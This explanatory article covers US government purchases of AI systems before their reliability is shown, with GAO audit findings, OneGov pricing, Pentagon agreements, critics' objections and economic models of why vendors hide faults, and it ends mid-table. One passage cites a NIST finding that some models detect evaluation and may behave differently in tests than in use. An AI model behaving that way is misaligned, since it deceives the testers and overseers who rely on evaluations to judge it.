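# Government purchase of AI systems before their reliability has been demonstrated

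## What does it mean to buy an AI system before its reliability is shown?

A government purchase of an AI system is early, in the sense used here, when the agency commits itself before anyone has shown that the system does its job reliably in the conditions where the agency will use it. An agency commits itself by doing something that makes it hard to withdraw, such as obligating money, promising a follow-on order, building the system into daily work or announcing the deal in public. The AI systems that agencies now buy from private suppliers are software that learned its behaviour from data. Agencies use them to read benefit claims, match faces at airports, draft planning documents and find objects in aerial imagery.

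### From requirement to renewal

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, divides a federal purchase into pre-award, award and post-award phases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). A buyer usually goes through six steps within those phases, and it can limit its own later choices at any of them.

The cycle starts with a requirement, a written statement of what the agency needs. No vendor has a contract yet, but the agency can already bind itself by promising the system in public or by setting money aside for it. The Defense Department funded Maven, its programme for detecting objects in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as fast as possible. Maven officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables.

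The agency then issues a solicitation, in which it publishes the requirement, invites offers and explains how it will compare them. An agency in a hurry can skip much of this by ordering under an existing contract. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did so for a generative AI tool that helps write disaster-planning documents for local communities. Under the existing terms, FEMA could not make the vendor test the tool after award.

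At award, the agency picks a vendor and signs an agreement. This is the most visible commitment, though the headline figure can overstate how much money the government has committed. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. It used other transaction agreements, which fall outside the standard federal procurement rules. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and the amount it has obligated can be far less.

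After delivery, the buyer checks what it received against the contract and owes payment once it accepts. Refusing to pay is the buyer's simplest remedy, so an agency that accepts a system on little evidence gives up much of its bargaining power.

Staff then begin to use the system on real work, which is called deployment. Even though nobody signs anything at this stage, abandoning the system becomes more expensive each month as managers move people to other tasks and technicians connect it to other databases.

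Renewal is the last step, and in principle the easiest place to stop. FEMA used another AI tool to assess storm and flood damage to buildings from aerial images. FEMA staff found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in the training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of it, so other FEMA staff who used the same contract would have had no written warning. FEMA then extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months. GAO gives no accuracy figure for the tool, and a rough damage map can be better than none after a hurricane, so the extension may have been sensible. By February 2026 FEMA had retired the tool.

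### The terms

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions of use. The same system can therefore be more reliable in one office than in another. Suppose a tool reads 97% of typed benefit claims correctly and 80% of handwritten ones. In an office where 90% of claims are typed, its overall reliability is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 95.3%. In an office where half the claims are handwritten, it is 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 88.5%, and the error rate is more than twice as high.

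Drift is a loss of accuracy over time as the data or the conditions of use change. If the first office closes its website and handwritten claims slowly rise to half of the total, the tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 88% there too.

The two main kinds of testing are developmental and operational. Developmental testing takes place while the system is being built, usually by or with the vendor, to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. In the claims example, the vendor's engineers run the tool on a stored set of forms. In operational testing, typical users work with the finished system in realistic conditions. Ordinary clerks, for example, use the claims tool for a month on the forms that arrive by post. The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) adds that, for weapons, realism includes an opposing force and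 its countermeasures, and users with no more training than they would have in the field. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, also calls for test articles that represent the production version and for end-to-end tests.

The two kinds of test often give different results. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) discusses a gap between the reliability that defence systems show in developmental tests and in operational ones, and proposes ways to reduce how often faults surface only in the operational tests. The gap is probably due partly to who runs the tests and where. A National Academies table for military IT systems describes developmental test conditions as generally benign and set by the programme office, with developers operating the system, while an independent agency runs the operational test. A vendor can therefore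 test a product honestly and at length without showing that it is reliable in use.

A milestone payment is one the buyer makes when a defined event occurs or a defined result is achieved. The claims office might pay a fifth of the price once the tool has read 1,000 unseen forms with no more than 50 errors.

Lock-in occurs when changing vendors costs so much that the buyer stays despite poor performance. After three years, the claims office may have trained hundreds of clerks on the tool and stored all their corrections in the vendor's own format. Switching might then not be worth the cost, even for a clearly better product.

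### Why one acceptance test does not settle the matter

A payroll program should produce the same figure from the same inputs every time, and a buyer can check that figure against the rules. Ordinary software also has bugs and updates, so AI differs from it in degree, but the difference is large.

AI systems get some share of cases wrong, and no one can list in advance which ones, so the buyer has to accept or reject an error rate estimated from a sample. Generative systems can also produce different outputs from the same input on different runs, so a single correct answer is weak evidence about the next one (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Their study, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It records what practitioners find hard and does not measure how often deployed systems fail.

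A recurring complaint is that scoring a system requires knowing the right answers, which often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or don't exist. For storm damage, the right answer may not be known until an inspector has visited the house. Rao and colleagues also note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

A model's performance also depends on the examples it learned from, which is why FEMA's staff worried about unfamiliar regions. The vendor knows the training data, while the buyer knows the cases the product will be used on. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems for students, argues that procurement contracts keep each side's knowledge from informing the other's decisions. Where that holds, neither side can easily predict how the product will do on the buyer's cases.

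The product also changes after purchase. Most of the contracts and agreements that GAO examined in depth were for services, in which the vendor supplies AI capabilities continuously. The vendor may replace the underlying model with a better one, or with one that is better on average but worse at the buyer's task. Either way, the original acceptance results come from a system that is no longer in use. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs USAi, a platform that offers several companies' chat models. GSA staff repeat a set of tests over time, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in public spaces, proposes that cities include periodic reviews and triggers for shutting a system down in the terms of purchase. A draft GSA clause, summarised in JD Supra's *GSA's New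 Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*, would have required contractors to notify the government of certain changes to their AI systems.

If acceptance is never quite final, a buyer that waited for complete proof would never buy anything. In practice, the buyer has to judge whether it has enough evidence to justify the size of its commitment.

### Trials, limited deployments and large orders

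The smallest commitment is a paid trial, in which the agency buys a demonstration or test while its real work carries on as before. Maven officials told GAO that they gave relatively small contracts to several vendors and tried out their products before making larger purchases. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ran a trial with a single vendor, SoKat, whose software searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. VA retired the system in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Buying the system before it was proven did limited damage, but VA wasted the chance to learn from the trial because it recorded no lessons, although it had several other AI purchases under way for suicide prevention.

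In a limited deployment, the system handles real cases, but only for some users, places or tasks. The agency gets evidence of how the system performs in use, which laboratory tests cannot provide, but members of the public may suffer the effects of its errors in the meantime.

A large order covers a whole fleet or department, or runs for years. The Army received proposals for AI targeting software for the XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licences for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles, and the Army turned the proposals down.

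Where a purchase falls on this scale depends on how hard it would be for the agency to leave if the results are bad, and contract value is an imperfect guide to that. A cheap prototype that carries the promise of a production order can commit an agency more than a contract with a $200 million ceiling under which it has ordered little.

### How much AI the US government is buying

Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, which give a rough idea of scale. Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that 37 agencies had more than 1,700 uses in 2024, over twice the 2023 figure. GAO's statement that reported federal use more than doubled in that year comes from her. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found nearly the same growth at 11 agencies, where total uses rose from 571 to 1,110 and generative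 AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, but estimates of the increase depend on the 2024 baseline. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Even some of that smaller rise reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had changed its reporting, not its strategy. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department, which counted 378 uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

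Not every AI use in the inventory is a purchase, because agencies build some systems themselves. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the projects with a listed stage were in pilot or pre-deployment. Contractors wholly or partly developed 72% of the fully deployed systems with a listed developer. The inventory is a poor source on reliability. Agencies class a use as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. More than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk measures. Someone may still have tested these systems, but outsiders cannot tell.

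### What GAO found inside the purchases

GAO's April 2026 report examines 13 individual AI acquisitions: four each from the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three from VA and two from GSA. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible. They picked the acquisitions for variety, and GAO calls the sample nongeneralizable. It can show that a problem occurs in federal AI buying and how it arises, but not how common it is.

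The report distinguishes agency-directed purchases from vendor-driven ones. In an agency-directed purchase, the agency decides what it needs and looks for it, which is slow but lets it write AI-specific terms into the contract. In a vendor-driven purchase, the company brings the capability to the agency. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra that was not in the requirements. Agencies can get new capabilities faster this way, but without AI terms in the contract they run a greater risk of unexpected costs and drift. *Fairness Theatre* describes a similar route across the public sector, where AI features enter existing systems through subscriptions, cheap purchases and donations without triggering a review. Such cases may involve no identifiable decision to buy AI, which leaves no obvious point at which to ask for evidence.

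GAO also asked officials at five agencies (the four above and the Commerce Department) what made AI hard to buy. It kept the issues that a majority raised, grouped them into six areas and confirmed that all five agencies faced each one.

| Challenge area | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Access to subject matter experts | VA staff buying a tool to assess benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor |
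| Protection of government data and intellectual property rights | FEMA could not share its damage assessments with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the rights at award |
| Traditional time frames and contract approaches | VA leaders said that a standard contract can take two years to award |
| Requirements definition and contract terms | VA's standard security language did not meet the needs of its claims tool |
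| Early testing and continuous evaluation | NIST officials said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist |
| AI pricing and overall cost | Army officials said that buyers budget for training a model and overlook the infrastructure it needs afterwards |

These are officials' own accounts, and procurement officials may be readier to blame slow rules than their own decisions. Still, the difficulties plausibly make one another worse. An agency without data scientists will find it hard to say what error rate it can tolerate, and if the contract names no error rate, the agency has little to test against. Slow procedures then encourage the agency to use existing contracts, to which it may be unable to add the missing terms, as happened with FEMA's planning tool.

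Officials at all the agencies said they had worked out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, GSA and VA require their staff to collect lessons from each purchase and share them. All four agreed, but GAO's online summary lists every recommendation as open.

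## Why do governments commit before the evidence is in?

Waiting for evidence has drawbacks, and officials who buy early usually think these outweigh the risk of getting a bad system. Some of their arguments are good, but they apply much better to some purchases than to others.

### The case for speed

Much of the delay in a normal purchase produces no evidence about whether the system works. VA leaders told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, and they blamed market research requirements and an approval process that can last up to a year. At that pace, they said, agencies are no longer buying innovation. An agency that spends two years on paperwork and six months on testing could buy far sooner by cutting the paperwork and keeping all the testing.

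The military services also repeat one another's tests. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes how each service sets its own standard of evidence. If the Air Force had a system that monitors aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would run an entirely new evaluation and would not have to read the Air Force's.

AI models also go out of date quickly, and may do so before a long test ends. This gives agencies a reason to buy soon, but an equally good reason to avoid long contracts. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, two early search engines that lost out to Google.

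Military buyers also argue that their rivals are buying AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in April 2026 that the US had to stay ahead in AI to respond faster than any adversary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). Delay does more harm when an opponent is improving, so this is a serious argument for air defence but a poor one for disaster-planning documents. The argument also holds only if the system works. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, describes how American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones that made errors, were hard to repair and succumbed to fairly basic jamming.

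A small supplier may not survive a long wait for a contract. A start-up with enough cash for 18 months can't wait two years for an award, and its investors may want to see a firm order before they put in more money. GAO lists award times among the concerns of companies that do not usually sell to the government. If agencies wait for proof of reliability, only large companies may be left to provide it. This does little to justify the recent American deals, though, since most of them went to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

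Perhaps the best argument for buying early is that some faults appear only in use. An agency can't learn from a laboratory test how its own staff will behave once they are used to a tool that is usually right. But it could learn much the same things from a trial or a limited deployment as from a large order, with less at stake.

Refusing to buy AI does not stop government staff from using it. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. An official tool may be safer than an unapproved one, even with little evidence that it is reliable, because the agency has some control over where its data goes.

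### When early purchase pays

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a working system is worth $2 million a month to an agency, a faulty one is worth nothing, and the chance of a serious fault is 30%. Suppose also that testing takes six months and would catch any serious fault.

If the agency buys now and the system works, it gains six extra months of use, worth $12 million. The chance of that is 70%, so the average gain is 0.7 × $12 million, or $8.4 million. There is a 30% chance that the system is faulty, so if a faulty purchase costs L, the average loss is 0.3 × L. The average gain and loss are equal when L is $8.4 million ÷ 0.3, or $28 million. Buying now therefore pays only if a faulty purchase would cost less than $28 million, including wasted fees, repairs and harm to the public.

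| Situation | Cost of a faulty purchase | Average result of buying now | Buying now pays if the chance of a fault is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency can cancel cheaply | $3 million | gain of $7.5 million | 80% |
| Break-even | $28 million | zero | 30% |
| Lock-in keeps the agency paying $1 million a month for three years | $36 million | loss of $2.4 million | 25% |
| The fault does grave, irreversible harm | $200 million | loss of $51.6 million | 6% |

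If cancelling costs little, the agency can reasonably try a system that will probably fail. When the potential harm is grave, even a fault rate of one in ten is too high. The $200 million figure for that harm is only a placeholder, since no sum makes up for a strike on the wrong building, and the people who suffer such harm rarely benefit from the faster service.

Real tests miss some faults. If the six-month test caught only half of the serious ones, waiting would prevent only half of the losses, and the break-even cost would double to $56 million. So an agency that expects to learn little from testing has more reason to buy now.

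A limited deployment can be worthwhile even when a full one is not. Suppose it brought in a tenth of the value of full deployment and capped the loss at $1 million. Its expected gain of $840,000 would exceed its expected loss of $300,000, even if full deployment could cost $200 million.

The 30% is the least well-supported number here. It has to be a guess because nobody has tested the system yet, and the people who know the system best are often the vendor and the officials who want to buy it.

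### OneGov and the one-dollar chatbot

US civilian agencies have recently been able to buy AI for almost nothing through OneGov, a GSA programme launched in April 2025 that negotiates terms for the whole government. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. A GSA spokesperson explained in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the earlier price was $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency, and xAI offered Grok for $0.42.

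An agency that buys an AI system at a promotional price commits very little at first, but the commitment grows as the agency comes to depend on the product. FedScoop reports that the prices were designed to remove the barrier to entry, and GSA has said that the deals speed up adoption. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted by FedScoop, argues that an agency that leaves when the promotion ends has to pay for another product and also undo months of dependency. A vendor that sells below cost may be counting on the difficulty of leaving.

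The first deals have begun to expire. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, OpenAI charges agencies by the token, a small unit of text, at half its usual rate and with no minimum spend (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic moved to a similar model later that October, with a 40% discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has kept its $0.47 price and extended the offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

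With no minimum spend, the contract still lets agencies leave cheaply. GSA also points out that the OpenAI deal gives them more than two years of stable, discounted prices per token. Their total bills may still vary, however. Wilkinson cites analysts who warn that usage-based costs are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the total. An agency that has reorganized its work around a nearly free tool must now budget for an uncertain sum or reorganize the work again.

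GSA credits the AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings. It probably calculated those savings against normal prices, which would overstate the benefit because agencies would have bought fewer licences at $191 each. The figure also doesn't measure how well the tools work.

### The Pentagon's agreements and its 2026 strategy

The Defense Department could lose a lot of money on a faulty AI purchase. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling, to develop agentic workflows, in which an AI system carries out a many-step task largely by itself (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI had told reporters in June that its prototype project was set up so that it could lead to a production agreement, even though nobody had yet settled what the applications would be, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping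 OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*.

The prototypes soon went into service as the basis of AI tools that now run on the department's classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's prototype agreement had a two-year term. On 27 February 2026, about eight months into that term, the company reportedly agreed to extend the work to classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called that deal "definitely rushed".

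Hegseth had made speed official policy in January, in an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. "Speed wins", he wrote, and the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what people intend. He told CDAO to arrange for military users to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* advises contractors that how often a company updates its models may come to matter more in the choice of supplier.

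The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute, including the department's own testing rules. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting and the authority to operate, which is official permission to run software on a network. The 30-day target still looks hard to meet. Courtney reports that an authority to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer, and that the board takes up obstacles case by case, without creating a standing route for new models.

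Hegseth wanted to get evidence from "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try a system and report back within days. He also told programme managers to insist on modular designs, so that other companies can replace parts of a system without the main contractor's help. Both ideas make a faulty purchase cheaper, because the department would find the fault sooner and could switch supplier more easily. His choice of measures is harder to defend. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on the mission, but heavy use may only mean that managers told their staff to use it.

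On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic's Claude had previously been the only AI platform allowed there. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said relying on any one partner was irresponsible. His concern about lock-in is fair, but the department had just fallen out with Anthropic, which had refused to extend its agreement to classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. A federal judge overturned the decision in August, but the dispute was still going on in October.

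Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July to ask how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a given use, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. She complained that the May announcement offered only usage as evidence of success. More than 1.3 million personnel had tried GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, in five months. An official gave the Washington Examiner a more useful example. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, a job that normally takes nine to 12 months. That would be a large saving if the orders were as good as usual, but the newspaper doesn't report their quality.

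In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would make the Department of Defense collect more information from its largest AI suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and material vulnerabilities within seven days of determining that they are material. The department could still buy as early as it does now, but it would learn about faults sooner.

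### The critics and the officials' replies

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the Department of Defense's July 2025 awards in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. She said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the department had allowed, and that published results suggested the four companies' models would not meet the usual standards for critical military systems. She accepted that some research contracts can start without such checks, but argued that these could not because the department had announced them as a way to address critical national security challenges. She pointed to Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Albon (2025) also reported this episode in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

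Khlaaf also rejected the idea that experiments are harmless. If the military trains a model further on sensitive data, outsiders may be able to extract that data from the model's answers. Small errors in routine paperwork can build up and affect decisions that depend on it.

A defence official replied by email that the department would assess the models' opportunities and risks during the prototype work and was managing risk throughout. This is a reasonable answer for a prototype, since its purpose is to identify those opportunities and risks. But the official would not say what the department had checked before the awards.

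Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, supported experiments but thought that operational use required confidence in the models, based on both the companies' tests and the government's own. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, because the government can do much more with those than with access alone. Anthropic said it does not share its weights. It cited its own safety testing and its models' rankings on public leaderboards for resisting manipulation and avoiding false statements, but these are no substitute for tests on military tasks.

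Khlaaf's first objection looks stronger in hindsight. Untested prototypes are normal, but within a year these had become the basis of tools on classified networks, and the department had published little about how it tested them. She has since criticised a requirement in the agreements that the companies forecast the risks of their own models. The reason given in the contracts is that AI companies have advanced methods of risk forecasting and a clear view of what is coming next. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts, and that asking them to report on their own products creates a conflict of interest. The companies probably know the most about their next models, so the department has good reason to ask them, but it also needs independent checks on what they say.

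Toh and Ayoub object to the whole policy. They argue that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested, and that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. The Pentagon may also lack the data to check how well the systems perform, because vendors treat much about them as proprietary.

Hegseth responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that delay is dangerous too. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the department now treats barriers, including those in test and evaluation, as "operational risks". He has also told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Toh and Ayoub doubt that this safeguard is enough, because commanders who are supposed to check an AI system's suggested targets may become too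 willing to accept them. An operational test could measure how often that happens, so the case for waiving tests is much weaker for targeting than for office software.

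## How can an early commitment give a vendor reason to hide faults?

A vendor usually knows more than the buyer about the faults in its system, because its engineers built it and have worked with it longest. An agency that buys before running its own tests therefore depends on the vendor to disclose those faults. Economic theory suggests that an early commitment can make the vendor less willing to do so, though only in some circumstances.

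### How the motive arises

Suppose a company is building a prototype for an agency, and the agency has said that a large order will follow if the prototype succeeds. A serious fault is then a threat to the order as well as an engineering problem. The company may already have hired staff or raised money because it expects the work.

An order is worth most to a company that will have no competitors for it. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) describes weapons programmes in which companies compete only for the development contract. The government then negotiates production prices, perhaps many years later, with the only company that can supply the weapon, and that company earns economic rents, which are profits above a normal competitive return. IDA stresses that neither side has behaved improperly, since the rents result partly from the type of contract. In a competitive market, a company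 that lost an order could find another about as profitable, so it would have less reason to hide a fault.

If serious testing comes late, a vendor that hides a fault is less likely to be caught before it has collected much of the money. It also has more time to repair the fault without telling anyone.

Officials may also make it less likely that faults will be discovered. A manager who has announced a system in public, or persuaded a legislature to pay for it, will be embarrassed if it fails and has little reason to order a demanding test. Rogerson (1994), in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process*, examines incentive problems within government as well as those between government and defence firms. Some project managers do not hear a warning, or ignore or overrule it, and carry on with a failing project. This is called the "deaf effect" and is the subject of a doctoral thesis,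 *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*.

### A simple model

Let V be the vendor's profit from the order, q the chance that the vendor loses the order if it discloses the fault, and d the chance that someone discovers the fault if the vendor hides it. If someone discovers a hidden fault, the vendor loses the order and also incurs a penalty F, which includes fines, damages and lost business elsewhere.

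A vendor that discloses the fault keeps the order with probability 1 − q, so on average it receives (1 − q)V. A vendor that hides the fault receives (1 − d)V − dF on average. Hiding pays when (1 − d)V − dF is greater than (1 − q)V, which simplifies to:

qV > d(V + F)

The left side is the average loss from disclosing the fault, and the right side is the average loss from hiding it. If V is $100 million, q is 0.5 and F is $50 million, disclosure costs the vendor $50 million on average. Hiding the fault costs d × $150 million on average, which is less if d is below one third. A vendor that cared only about money would therefore hide the fault if the chance of discovery were 20%, since hiding it would cost $30 million on average, but would disclose it if the chance were 50%, since hiding it would cost $75 million.

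| Change to the base case | Hiding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| The order is worth $10 million | 8% |
| The order is worth $500 million | 45% |
| The penalty is $200 million | 17% |
| Disclosure has a 10% chance of losing the order | 7% |
| Disclosure has a 90% chance of losing the order | 60% |

A fixed penalty has less effect on larger orders. When V is very large compared with F, the threshold is close to q, so the vendor gains by hiding a fault whenever the chance that it will come out is lower than the chance that disclosing it would lose the order. The vendor's choice also depends heavily on how likely the buyer is to cancel over a reported fault. If buyers rarely do, the vendor has little to gain by hiding one.

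These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the fact that many people report faults because they are honest or worry about the users. It also leaves out two factors that make hiding faults more attractive.

To collect the penalty, a buyer may have to prove that the vendor knew about the fault. This is hard with AI because a fault is often a high error rate on certain kinds of cases, which the vendor can plausibly claim it didn't expect. If the buyer could prove knowledge only one time in five, the average penalty would fall from $50 million to $10 million. Hiding the fault would then be profitable as long as the chance of discovery was below 45%.

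The vendor can also hide a fault while trying to fix it. Suppose a test would catch the fault 60% of the time, but the vendor has an even chance of repairing it first. The chance of discovery is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, which is just low enough to make hiding worthwhile if the repair costs little. The buyer may be no worse off if the repair works, but if it fails, the buyer has lost months in which it could have changed its plans.

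### How much is due to committing early?

Vendors competing for a first award also have reason to hide faults, and the threshold in the model is the same for them. If a bidder has a one-in-four chance of winning, and only the winner risks a penalty, its average returns from hiding and from disclosing are both a quarter of what they would be if it had already won, so hiding still brings the higher return when d is below one third.

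Competition may strengthen the motive to hide faults, because an agency with three other bidders can easily drop one that admits to a serious fault. If competition raised q to 0.8, hiding the fault would leave the vendor better off unless the chance of discovery exceeded 53%. An agency therefore can't remove the motive just by waiting to commit. Waiting can improve its chance of finding the fault before it pays, but only if it uses the time for testing.

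An early commitment can also make a vendor more candid. If an agency has rebuilt its work around a system, or its managers ignore bad news, it is unlikely to cancel over a fault the vendor reports, so the vendor loses little by reporting it. A vendor probably has the most reason to hide faults when it expects a large order, the agency can still withdraw easily, and serious tests are a long way off.

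If the agency cannot cancel the order, the vendor no longer risks losing it by disclosing a fault, but it may still want to avoid the cost of repairs. If the repair costs $20 million, a vendor that discloses the fault pays that amount. A vendor that hides the fault pays nothing unless someone discovers it, in which case it pays for the repair plus the same $50 million penalty, or $70 million in total. Hiding the fault therefore has a lower expected cost when d × $70 million is less than $20 million, where d is the chance of discovery. This is true when d is below 20/70, or about 29%. That threshold is close to the one in the base case, so a binding order does not by itself make a vendor honest.

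If the buyer pays for repairs, the vendor has little reason to hide faults to avoid repair costs. A vendor that earns a fee on repairs might even want to report them. But it would also have less reason to prevent faults, and it might still hide them to protect its reputation with other customers.

### Why a vendor's silence may not give it away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should draw conclusions from a vendor's silence. Suppose that four companies sell tools for reading benefit claims, with accuracies of 98%, 94%, 90% and 86%, and that each can prove its figure at no cost. If all four stayed silent, buyers would assume the average of 92%, so the companies at 98% and 94% would do better to publish. Buyers would then expect the two silent tools to average 88%, so the company at 90% would publish as well. Only the company at 86% would stay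 silent, and buyers could infer from its silence that its tool was the least accurate.

This process is called unravelling, and if it always worked, vendors would gain nothing by hiding anything. But it works only if buyers know the vendor has the information, the vendor can easily prove its claims, and buyers are suspicious of silence. Any of these conditions can fail in an AI purchase. A vendor may never have tested its product on cases like the agency's, so its silence could mean that it doesn't know. It may even avoid such a test so as not to find out. Good results on the vendor's own data prove little about the agency's cases. And an official who wants to buy quickly may not be suspicious.

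People also withhold information in laboratory experiments. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* reports experiments in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to their expectations of how the other player would react, which were accurate on average. Many probably withheld information because they correctly expected the other player to be too trusting.

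UCLA Anderson Review describes a theoretical paper by Jonathan Libgober, Beatrice Michaeli and Elyashiv Wiedman about investors who hear news from third parties but aren't sure it is relevant to a company. In that situation, managers don't always disclose good news, and they sometimes disclose bad news. An agency is in much the same position when it hears about another customer's trouble with a similar AI system, because it can't tell whether the vendor's silence means its own version is unaffected.

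A penalty for withholding bad news makes silence more reassuring. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) model companies that risk a lawsuit if they fail to disclose bad news. The risk leads companies to announce less good news, presumably because investors start to treat silence as a good sign. Marinovic and Varas conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors. They write about capital markets, where a fall in the share price can alert investors to what a company withheld, but an agency may have no comparable signal that its AI system is making more mistakes than the vendor expected.

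### Why acting on a warning has a cost

In the simple model, a buyer can always get more candour by promising to cancel less often. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, explain what the buyer gives up by cancelling and by not cancelling. In their model, a principal (here, the agency) hires an agent (the vendor) to carry out a project. The agent chooses how hard to work, which the principal cannot see, and then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed. The agent reports this to the principal, who decides whether to cancel.

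The principal wants the agent both to work hard and to warn early of problems, but the possibility of cancellation makes it harder to encourage both. The result of a finished project is some evidence of how hard the agent worked. A cancelled project doesn't provide that evidence, so an agent who did little can blame bad luck. The principal also has to pay something to an agent whose warning leads to cancellation, because otherwise the agent would always claim that the project was going well.

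A simple example using Levitt and Snyder's formulas shows the size of the effect. Suppose a project earns the buyer $60 million if it works and loses $60 million if it fails, before paying the vendor. The buyer expects to lose money on any project with less than a 50% chance of success. Serious effort costs the vendor $1 million. Without that effort, the project's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With it, higher chances become more likely, so that a chance of 80% is twice as likely as one of 40%, and the average rises from one half to two thirds. The buyer cannot fine the vendor, so the lowest possible pay is zero.

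| When the buyer cancels | Pay for success | Pay if the vendor warns and the buyer cancels | Pay for failure without warning | Average pay | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
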